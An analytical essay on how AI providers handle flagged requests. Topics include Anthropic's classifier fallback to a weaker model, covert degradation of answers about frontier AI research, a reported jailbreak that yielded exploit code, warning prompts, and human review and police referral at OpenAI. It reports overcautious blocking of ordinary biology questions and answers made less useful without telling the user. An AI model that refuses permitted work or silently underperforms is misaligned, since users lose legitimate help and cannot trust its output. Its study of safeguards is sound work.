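One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. The overall rate of 36% doesn't mean much, because it depends on how many of the eight subjects are close to biology and includes 11 virology questions that the author expected the classifiers to flag. The author emphasises that high-school biology questions were blocked more often than virology questions, but with so few questions, a gap that large would appear about one time in ten even if the true rates were equal.

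The result for high-school biology is harder to dismiss, and it fits Anthropic's statement that it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. The classifier was apparently working as Anthropic designed it, so the problem was more the policy than the classifier's accuracy.

The author received the blocks as error messages, not as answers from Opus 4.8. The report warns that one such error can stop a larger job shared by several AI agents.

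Independent benchmark companies had to decide how to score a model that sometimes handed its questions to another. Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5 fell back on about 8% of the tasks in its main index and included Opus 4.8's answers in the score. Vals AI published two sets of scores, reported in *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*:

| Test | Opus 4.8 answers flagged questions | Refusals count as failures |
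|---|---|---|
| Vals Index (overall) | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 93.18% | 55.56% |

Fable 5's overall score hardly changed, but its rank on GPQA Diamond fell from second to 94th. The difference between its two GPQA Diamond scores implies that Opus 4.8 supplied about two-fifths of the correct answers in the higher one. Fallback was far better than refusal for scientists with honest questions.

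But if Opus 4.8 can answer these questions so well, keeping them from Fable 5 protects hardly anyone. Fallback reduces harm only on tasks where the stronger model can do something the weaker one can't, and those are also the tasks where honest users lose the most.

Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long tasks, gives some idea of that loss. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone. When the safeguards switched to Opus 4.8, the pass rate was 17.6%. The diverted tasks were probably no harder, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on the whole benchmark (24.0%) as on the tasks that Fable 5 handled alone (23.8%). Fallback therefore seems to have reduced users' chance of success by a little under a quarter, whereas a refusal would have reduced it to zero. By the earlier test for a middle response, fallback is worth using unless it lets through more than about three-quarters of the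 harm.

These figures are rough. The evaluators reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks, but the combined pass rate of 22.0% implies that Opus 4.8 contributed to only about 15% of them. The evaluators may have counted refused and diverted tasks differently.

### Hidden limits on AI research

Anthropic's 319-page system card for Fable 5 described another safeguard, for requests about developing frontier AI models, such as designing the infrastructure to train them. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would make the answers less useful without telling the user. Its methods included changing the user's prompt, steering the model's internal activity and fine-tuning a small part of the model. Anthropic was worried about speeding up rival developers who might not have adequate safeguards.

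The journalist Sharon Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers began objecting within hours of the release.

Anthropic later explained the secrecy in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026). It said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so the safeguard has to be robust, which takes time. An invisible one can have a narrower target, which Anthropic said allowed it to release the model quickly with very few false positives. This argument has some merit, because an attacker who sees a notice knows to rephrase the request, as does one who gets an openly partial answer.

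In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, the open-model researcher Nathan Lambert argued against secrecy. He found the visible cybersecurity and biology filters frustrating but thought Anthropic was entitled to use them. He objected mainly to a model becoming less intelligent without the user being told, which he said made it impossible to trust Fable 5 for building models.

This objection is stronger than the 0.03% figure makes it seem. Like disguised partial answers, a hidden safeguard gives users a reason to doubt even the answers it never touched. A researcher who would have switched tools after an open block might instead spend days following bad advice. Users also can't report false positives they don't know about, which makes it hard for Anthropic or anyone else to check whether such errors are rare.

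Some critics objected to the restriction itself, and telling users about it doesn't answer their objections. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI complained that Anthropic was using its best model for frontier research while threatening to sabotage others who tried to do the same. Willison welcomed the end of the secrecy but wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category.

Anthropic apologised the day after the release and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff". It announced that flagged requests about frontier AI development would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, and that developers would receive a reason for each refusal. According to a changelog dated June 11 in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the earlier version described the initial form of these safeguards. The company also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. That seems acceptable in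 exchange for disclosure, because users can at least see those errors and work around them.

Even a visible fallback can be easy to miss. Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log entry, not in the answer, so benchmark evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had answered. An automated system that reads only the answers would also miss the switch.

### A bypass and a stricter classifier

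On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government applied export controls that required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. In *Redeploying Fable 5*, Anthropic reports that many weaker models, including Opus 4.8, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. If so, the bypass gave an attacker no more help than the fallback model, Opus 4.8, could provide.

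Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to Anthropic, the technique revealed only routine defensive work, so the stricter classifier probably did more to restore confidence in the safeguards than to prevent harm.

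### Four levels of risk

After the relaunch, Anthropic published the policy behind its cybersecurity classifiers. It sorts requests into four levels:

| Level | Examples | Intended response on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, testing a client's defences by breaking in | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to trusted users |
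| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing logs | Allow |

A request for ransomware and a request to test a client's network both trigger Fable 5's classifiers, so the classifiers don't distinguish between the top two levels. Opus 4.8, which receives the flagged requests, has its own safeguards and may help with one and refuse the other. Together, the two models can respond with a full-strength answer, a weaker answer or a refusal. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes monitoring as another possible outcome for cybersecurity prompts, besides allowing or blocking them.

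Anthropic's measure of severity also depends on what other tools can do. The company wants to stop Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that no other widely available model can find, but not from finding those that many models can. Its draft scale for rating jailbreaks applies the same principle to Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have been severe if it had led a model to find the flaw before anyone else could, but the same jailbreak would get the lowest rating today because every scanner detects the flaw.

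This is a sensible way to decide when fallback is useful, but rules set this way go out of date. As competing models improve, the rules may still block an ability that was rare at launch but that anyone can now get elsewhere.

### Retuning the classifiers

Anthropic announced its first major loosening on August 7. It had rewritten the biology classifier's "constitution", the written rules that separate allowed requests from restricted ones, to describe harmless uses in detail. Experts inside and outside the company commented on the changes, and Anthropic then made new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products.

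By then, the fallback model for biology was Opus 5, which is newer than Opus 4.8 but less capable in biology than Fable 5. The change mainly helped healthcare professionals and people asking about symptoms, lab results or coursework. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered the fallback, so a toxicologist with a legitimate question about sedatives would probably still get an answer from Opus 5. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, quotes one observer joking that Fable 5 still refuses basic biology questions, and reports that some users had seen sessions stop partway through a task.

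The 85% figure covers only biology. Suppose biology causes 80% of fallbacks in a consumer app and 10% on a platform for programmers. The new classifier would remove 68% of all fallbacks in the app but only 8.5% on the platform, where programmers might not notice any difference.

The figure also doesn't measure how much the classifier improved. Anthropic could have reduced fallbacks by raising the threshold, which would also have let more dangerous requests through. Anthropic says its new classifier is better at distinguishing harmless requests from dual-use ones, and that it checked that harmful and dual-use research content would still "generally trigger" the new classifier. The claim is plausible because the old rules covered nearly everything in biology, which left a lot of room for improvement. But an outsider would need the rate of missed requests before and after the change to confirm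 it.

The cybersecurity safeguards changed next, with the release of Fable 5.1 on September 1. Logan Kelly, on the company blog of Waxell, quotes Anthropic's estimate that Claude Code users would see about 60% fewer interventions per session from these safeguards. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* describes the change as a 60% reduction in false positives.

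A classifier that intervenes 60% less often doesn't necessarily produce 60% fewer false positives, and it may miss more dangerous requests. Suppose the old classifier intervened on 80 harmless requests and 20 dangerous ones, and the new one intervenes on 40 requests in total. If the new one still catches all 20 dangerous requests, false positives have fallen by 75%. If it catches only 8 of them, false positives have fallen by 60%, but it misses 12 dangerous requests that the old classifier would have caught.

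According to Anthropic's safety document for Fable 5.1, the company chose a wider safety margin because the model was better at cybersecurity. It also updated the safeguards to produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch, although they were still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's.

### Fable 5.2

Anthropic kept strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable 5.2, released on November 9, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Its current help page, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, covers all three Fable versions and gives no false-positive rates. On that page, Anthropic tells cybersecurity users to expect "high fallback rates" and doesn't recommend the models for professional biology research or drug development.

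Flagged requests about biology, chemistry or frontier AI development now go to Opus 5, while requests about offensive cybersecurity still go to the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic doesn't explain the difference there, but Opus 5 may be too capable at hacking to be a safe fallback. A company that uses this method has to keep checking whether its fallback model is weak enough for each subject.

Anthropic has also replaced fallback with hard refusal in one case. An earlier version of its help page, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, listed attempts to extract the model's summarised reasoning among the requests that could fall back. The classifiers now block these attempts, and no other model answers. Few honest users need to extract a model's reasoning, so an answer from a weaker model would presumably help almost nobody.

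Fallback can also affect later requests. In Anthropic's apps, the conversation stays with Opus until the user switches back. If the original message is still in the conversation, it may trigger the classifier again. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and web pages, so a user can lose access to Fable because of text they didn't write.

Users can turn fallback off. A flagged request then pauses the conversation, and the user can edit the message or choose another model. This would suit someone who needs to know which model produced a response, such as a benchmark evaluator.

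Fallback can also cost honest users money. When Anthropic's biology, distillation or frontier-development classifiers block a request before any answer appears, Anthropic charges for that request and separately for the answer from Opus. A biologist with a harmless question may therefore pay for a false alarm. Anthropic doesn't charge for requests blocked at that stage in other categories. It says the charge for blocked requests is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards, and that the three charged categories had its lowest false-positive rates as of September.

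### How many harmful requests get through

Anthropic has published several results on how well the safeguards resist attack, but none measures how often the safeguards miss requests in ordinary use. Before the launch, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a range of harmful behaviour, and found none. The UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a brief test. Another outside partner tried single-message requests for help with cyberattacks, with and without 30 public jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none.

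These results suggest that the safeguards were hard to defeat completely. They don't rule out narrower failures, and the government learned of Amazon's bypass within three days of the launch. The later figure of over 99% covers only the technique in Amazon's report, so a classifier could achieve it and still miss a different technique.

Missed requests are hard to measure in real traffic because nobody knows which of the requests that passed were harmful. A company would have to search a huge number of harmless conversations for a few dangerous ones, some of them written to look innocent. Anthropic made such a search easier by requiring that all traffic to Mythos-class models, including traffic from business customers, be stored for 30 days. It planned to use the data to find new jailbreaks, attacks spread over many requests, and false positives.

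The storage rule discouraged some outsiders from checking the system. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have kept the foundation's private questions. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic announced a system that would store the data in cloud infrastructure controlled by the customer, and planned to release it to businesses later in the year.

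### Trusted access

Fallback still treats a hospital's security team and a criminal alike if they send the same words. For high-risk cybersecurity work, Anthropic argues that the difference is who is doing it and with what authorisation, which a classifier often can't determine from the text.

Anthropic's solution is to vary the safeguards by user. At launch, it gave a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards. It also planned to give selected biology researchers a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones. A vaccine researcher, for example, would then get more help with viruses but not with hacking.

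This makes sense in decision theory because the probability of harm depends on who is asking. Suppose one in 20 anonymous people who ask for a certain exploit plans to misuse it, compared with one in 2,000 verified security staff. Under the losses in the earlier worked example, the anonymous user should get a partial answer and the verified user a full one, even though a text classifier would give both requests the same score.

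Anthropic has widened this access. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes Fable 5 as a first step and sets out plans to expand the company's Cyber Verification Program. By the release of Mythos 5.2, organisations could apply through that program or one for the life sciences.

Verification has its own errors. A criminal might steal a trusted account, or an employee of an approved organisation might misuse one. A student or independent researcher may have a good reason to ask but no organisation to apply through, and would have to keep using the weaker model, however harmless their work. Trusted access also gives the provider a lot of power over who can do advanced research, which is close to what Howard and other critics disliked about the limits on AI development.

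Anthropic uses a less formal version of the same idea on its Opus models. Its work to reduce false positives includes considering "a range of account trust signals", according to its help page for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. This could help people who never apply for special access. But a user who doesn't know which signals count can't tell why a colleague got an answer to the same question, or correct a mistake in the system's assessment of their own account.

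## Warnings and human review in deployed systems

Fallback changes the answer that a flagged user gets. A company can also show a warning to try to change what the user does next, or pass the case to a person who can read the whole conversation. Social media and pornography sites have tried warnings on a large scale, and researchers have measured both how people felt about them and what they did afterwards.

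### Asking people to reconsider

In early 2021, Twitter tested a prompt that appeared when someone was about to post an offensive reply. A classifier triggered the prompt when its score for a reply passed a set threshold, up to twice a day for each user. The user could send the reply as written, edit it or delete it. Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico (2021), in *Reconsidering Tweets*, randomly divided 219,052 users into a group that saw the prompt and a group that didn't, and followed them for six weeks.

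Prompted users sent 6.4% fewer offensive replies than unprompted users, an average of 5.80 compared with 6.20. They sent about as many replies overall, so the prompt didn't seem to silence them. The reduction is small partly because only about a third of offensive replies were eligible for a prompt. Users cancelled 9% of the replies that triggered one and edited 22%. Many of the edits were cosmetic, such as putting asterisks in a swear word, and annotators judged only about a third of the edited replies inoffensive. Users therefore cancelled or cleaned up about one in six of the replies that triggered a prompt.

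Prompting also seemed to affect later behaviour. About 13% fewer users in the prompted group wrote a fifth eligible reply. (The paper's discussion puts this at 20%, which doesn't match its own counts.) Frequent offenders reacted to their first prompt much like everyone else. Users cancelled 11% of replies at the first prompt and a smaller share each time after that.

Twitter compared the prompt with no intervention, not with a block. A block would have stopped every flagged reply, and annotators agreed that 95% of those replies were toxic. But their definition of toxic included comments that were merely rude, which most services allow. A prompt seems best suited to content like this, which the policy permits but the company wants less of. It adds one extra tap for a harmless user, so it can be worth having even though it leaves most of the harm in place. It would be a poor response to someone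 planning a poisoning, because it is unlikely to change their mind.

### A warning with an offer of help

When people search for child sexual abuse material, a warning can only supplement a block, not replace it, because the material is illegal. Pornhub has shown UK users a warning since early 2021 when they search for a banned term. The list of banned terms has more than 28,000 entries, according to the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that works against such material. In March 2022 the site added a chatbot called reThink, which gave prepared answers and referred users to Stop It Now, an anonymous support service for people worried about their sexual behaviour. Some users complained to the chatbot that they weren't getting the results they wanted, so the site was apparently also blocking the searches.

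Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues (2024), in *reThink Chatbot Evaluation*, had no data from before the warning, so they couldn't measure its effect. But they could estimate the chatbot's additional effect, because Pornhub switched the chatbot off for four weeks in the summer of 2023.

| Month | What users saw | Share of searches that triggered the warning |
|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | Warning only | 0.101% |
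| July 2022 | Warning and chatbot | 0.080% |
| July 2023 | Warning only | 0.088% |

If the share had fallen steadily from 2021 to 2023, it would have been about 0.094% in July 2022. The actual share was 15% lower, which is a rough estimate of the chatbot's effect. The estimate is rough because nobody assigned users at random, and Pornhub had changed the wording of the warning twice in the two months before it switched off the chatbot.

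About 82% of the sessions that triggered a warning triggered only one. Scanlan and colleagues describe the users in these sessions as desisting, but without an unwarned group we can't tell how many would have searched only once anyway. Some may have opened a private browser window, which would appear in the data as a new session, or gone to another site. Scanlan and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

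Few people took up the offer of help. The chatbot appeared about 2.8 million times and received 1,656 requests for information, or about one for every 1,700 appearances. It led to 490 visits to the Stop It Now website, and the helpline identified 68 calls and chats from 46 people who had probably come through the warning or the chatbot. Use of the chatbot peaked at 10 p.m., after the helpline had closed. Even so, the chatbot supplied about a fifth of the support website's new users, and a plain block would not have shown these people where to get help.

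Randomised trials give firmer evidence that a warning works better than no warning. Prichard, Scanlan and Krone (2022), in *Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images*, built a decoy website and randomly assigned 528 people who tried to enter it. Of those who saw no warning before the landing page, 60% tried to go further. That fell to 43% among those who first saw a warning that sharing sexual images of people who appear under 18 is illegal, and to 38% among those who saw the warning with an animation. CrimeSolutions, a US Department of Justice site that reviews crime prevention research, rates warnings of this kind "Effective".

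The decoy trials measure one decision about one unfamiliar website, so they can't show whether people looked elsewhere. A newer study took place during real searches for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Protect Children's *Preventive Pathways* (2026) describes it as one of the largest of its kind and concludes that warnings can interrupt such searches and redirect people to anonymous support. The organisation's earlier review, *Online Warning Messages for CSAM Prevention* (2025), also called warnings promising but noted gaps in the research.

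### OpenAI's child-safety warnings

OpenAI brought the same approach to ChatGPT on November 16, 2026. Its *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* describes the aim as interrupting harmful behaviour and pointing people toward help. ChatGPT already blocked requests for material that sexualises children. Someone who makes such a request now also sees a warning that explains the consequences and directs them to specialist support. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), OpenAI also removes the conversation and pauses the person's access for 24 hours, but keeps the support available. Repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions and eventually account closure or a report to the authorities.

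The advisers included Joel Scanlan, who led the reThink evaluation, and the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, which runs Stop It Now. Unlike reThink, OpenAI's design adds a penalty. If people make fewer such requests after seeing the warning, it will be hard to know whether the explanation, the offer of help or the pause was responsible.

The results that OpenAI published with the announcement concern a different tool, a classifier that detects abusive images, so they don't show whether the warnings work. In an evaluation on user-uploaded images, OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones. The company also reported that flagged images were about twice as likely to contain abuse. This follows from the first result, because finding the same number of abusive images among roughly half as many flags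 doubles the share that are abusive.

OpenAI could test the warnings without giving anyone illegal material. It could block every request, as it does now, randomly vary whether the user also sees an offer of help or gets a 24-hour pause, and measure whether the user tries again. The trial would also show how often the warning reaches the wrong person. A survivor describing their own abuse may use many of the same words as an offender, and a removed conversation and a suspended account could be worse for the survivor than an ordinary refusal. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have jointly commissioned guidance on how AI systems should respond to such disclosures.

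### Human review as a queue

OpenAI's image classifier also gives each image a score to guide human reviewers, as Technopolis News' *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (2026) reports. In most human review, software ranks cases by such scores, and reviewers work down from the top until they run out of time. The number of reviewers therefore determines the score below which cases go unreviewed, even if nobody chose that threshold.

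Suppose a company scans one million conversations, of which 0.1%, or 1,000, are dangerous. Its classifier flags 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. That produces 900 correct flags and 9,990 false ones, so only about one in 12 flagged conversations is dangerous, even though the classifier seems accurate.

Suppose the reviewers can read only 2,000 conversations, and the 2,000 with the highest scores include 600 of the dangerous ones. If the classifier had flagged conversations without scoring them, the reviewers would have had to pick 2,000 at random.

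| What reviewers read | Conversations read | Dangerous ones found | Share that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every flagged conversation | 10,890 | 900 | 8% |
| The 2,000 with the highest scores | 2,000 | 600 | 30% |
| 2,000 flagged conversations at random | 2,000 | about 165 | 8% |

With the same staff and classifier, reviewers find more than three times as many dangerous conversations when the system keeps the scores instead of reducing them to labels. This gain depends on the scores ranking cases correctly, which some models do much better than others.

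The 300 dangerous conversations that the classifier flagged but nobody read were missed because there were too few reviewers. In the earlier decision-theory example, each review had a fixed cost, which determined the threshold. A company with a full queue has in effect set a much higher cost per review. Hiring more reviewers might do more good than improving the classifier.

The ranking should also account for severity, so that a conversation with a 5% chance of preceding a mass shooting ranks above one with a 60% chance of preceding shoplifting.

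Reviewers make mistakes too. Suppose they read all 10,890 flagged conversations, recognise 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly refer 2% of the harmless ones to the police. The police would get 810 justified reports and about 200 unjustified ones. But probably far fewer than one conversation in a thousand involves someone planning violence. If only ten conversations in the million were dangerous, the police would get about 8 justified reports and still about 200 unjustified ones.

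OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes automated systems that flag accounts or conversations for trained reviewers, who read the flagged activity in context. The reviewers can dismiss the case, close the account or escalate the case. A small number of cases go to a deeper investigation with structured criteria, and OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Users can appeal enforcement decisions.

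Reviewers can also look for patterns across messages that seem harmless individually, but only if the software flags part of the pattern.

### The account that OpenAI didn't report

Canadian police allege that an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25 in the town of Tumbler Ridge in February 2026, then killed herself. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police.

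The automated system and the queue had both worked, and the case reached human reviewers. They had to decide whether the account broke OpenAI's rules and whether to refer it to the police. They banned the account but did not refer it. In a letter to the Canadian government on February 26, OpenAI's vice president of global policy explained that the reviewers "did not identify credible and imminent planning", the threshold for a referral (O'Leary, 2026).

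About a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to notify the police after the user described gun violence over several days, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Banned Tumbler Ridge Suspect’s ChatGPT Account in 2025, Didn’t Alert Police*, which summarises reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police after the attack on February 10.

The reviewers may have applied the rule correctly, since the attack came eight months later and so perhaps wasn't imminent in June. That suggests a problem with the rule. Waiting for a threat to become imminent makes sense only if someone can keep watching and act later. Once OpenAI banned the account, it could no longer monitor it, and nobody else had been told to watch. The user also had a second account, which OpenAI's system for detecting returning banned users found only after the police had released the attacker's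 name.

OpenAI had changed its criteria in the months before the letter. Mental health and behavioural experts now help assess difficult cases, and a user no longer has to mention the target, means and timing of an attack for OpenAI to make a referral. O'Leary wrote that under the new rules OpenAI would refer the account if it discovered it today. She also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic checks on the automated systems' thresholds.

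We should be cautious about the claim that OpenAI would now refer this account, because the people making it know what happened next. The claim also leaves out how many other accounts would meet the new criteria, and nearly all of their owners may be harmless. The change suggests an easy improvement. When a company lowers its threshold, it could search its recent bans for cases that now qualify. If OpenAI did this, it evidently didn't find the Tumbler Ridge account, or didn't refer it.

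Decision theory shows why the right threshold is hard to set. Suppose that failing to prevent an attack is 1,000 times as bad as reporting a harmless person. If a report always prevented the attack, OpenAI should refer anyone with more than about a 0.1% chance of carrying one out. If reports prevented only one attack in ten, the threshold would rise to about 1%. Both figures are far below what most people would call credible, but at 0.1% the police could receive hundreds of reports about harmless people for each real attacker, and would have less time for each report. OpenAI therefore can't set the threshold from the stakes alone, because each report does less good as the police receive more of them.

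Nobody outside OpenAI can yet check where its threshold lies in practice. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company will publish a Community Safety Report in 2027. The most useful figures would be how many accounts OpenAI bans for violence, how many of those it refers to the police, and how many referrals the police consider worth pursuing.

### Telling a parent instead of the police

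Police referral is the most severe kind of escalation, and OpenAI has added milder ones. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can get a notice when the automated system and human reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress, but they can't see the conversations. Moon (2026) reports in *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off* that OpenAI extended the notices in July 2026 to cover teenagers who break its rules on violence. In April, OpenAI also announced plans to let adults name a trusted contact.

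A notice to a parent usually does less damage than a police report if the suspicion is wrong, so it can have a lower threshold. Vidhya Ramalingam, who runs the violence-prevention company Moonshot, told SecurityBrief Asia that such notices are a "critical first step" that lets families intervene early. The notices could still do harm, for example if a teenager's distress is about the parent who gets the message.

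Outside tests suggest that alerts to parents often fail to arrive. In Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October 2026, testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and no alert followed. Overall, 450 prompts triggered two parent alerts, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026), which also reports that OpenAI disputed the findings. A December study by the Center for Countering Digital Hate found that alerts varied across four countries, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Generated a Zero-Calorie Meal Plan* (2026).

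A miss rate can't be calculated from two alerts in 450 prompts, because some prompts may not have called for one. A system that looks for patterns over time may also react less to a new account with a short history. But the lack of an alert after explicit talk of suicide is hard to excuse. The institute worries that the feature could give parents false confidence, and a parent who relies on an alert that never comes may be worse off than one who never expected it.

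### What escalation costs

Escalation, unlike refusal, means that someone else reads the conversation. In the illustrative queue, reviewing every flag would expose the conversations of 9,990 people who had done nothing dangerous to find 900 who had. OpenAI limits its reviewers' access and binds them to confidentiality, which reduces the harm from each reading but not the number of readings. In the letter, O'Leary acknowledges the conflict between users' privacy and public safety.

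Wrongly reporting a user to the police does more damage than wrongly refusing a request, because the user can rephrase a refused question, but a police report is hard to take back. A novelist who tests a plot about a shooting could get a visit from the police and have trouble proving that they weren't planning one. OpenAI's appeals process covers its own enforcement decisions, and restoring an account doesn't undo a report already made to the police.

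Other organisations also do some of the review. When OpenAI finds child sexual abuse material, it reports it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a US nonprofit that reviews the reports and sends them to the police. In its figures for the first half of 2025, OpenAI says it may submit several reports about the same user or image, so the number of reports overstates the number of offenders. In its *Child Protection Blueprint*, OpenAI aims for reports that investigators can act on more quickly. Precision matters more in these reports than in refusals because every false flag that passes review takes investigators' time away from real cases.

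People may stop asking for help, and this harm is the hardest to measure. The best evidence comes from the reThink helpline, where several callers were panicking after a single warning because they thought they were on a watch list or would go to jail. These callers did make contact, but nobody can count the people who were too frightened to. One user interviewed about mental health chatbots avoided the US crisis line for a similar reason.

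If people with violent or suicidal thoughts expect ChatGPT to report them, some will stop mentioning those thoughts. The model then can't calm them down or suggest support, and the classifier has nothing to flag. A lower referral threshold could therefore catch fewer dangerous people than calculated. But the decoy-site trials show that a warning about the law deters some people, and a known risk of being reported might do the same.

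Stop It Now handles this conflict by being anonymous and separate from the website that shows the warning. OpenAI's new child-safety warnings also send people to outside specialists, but the warnings appear on a service that keeps an account for each user and may eventually report that user. OpenAI could measure whether people accept help on those terms by counting how many follow the link.
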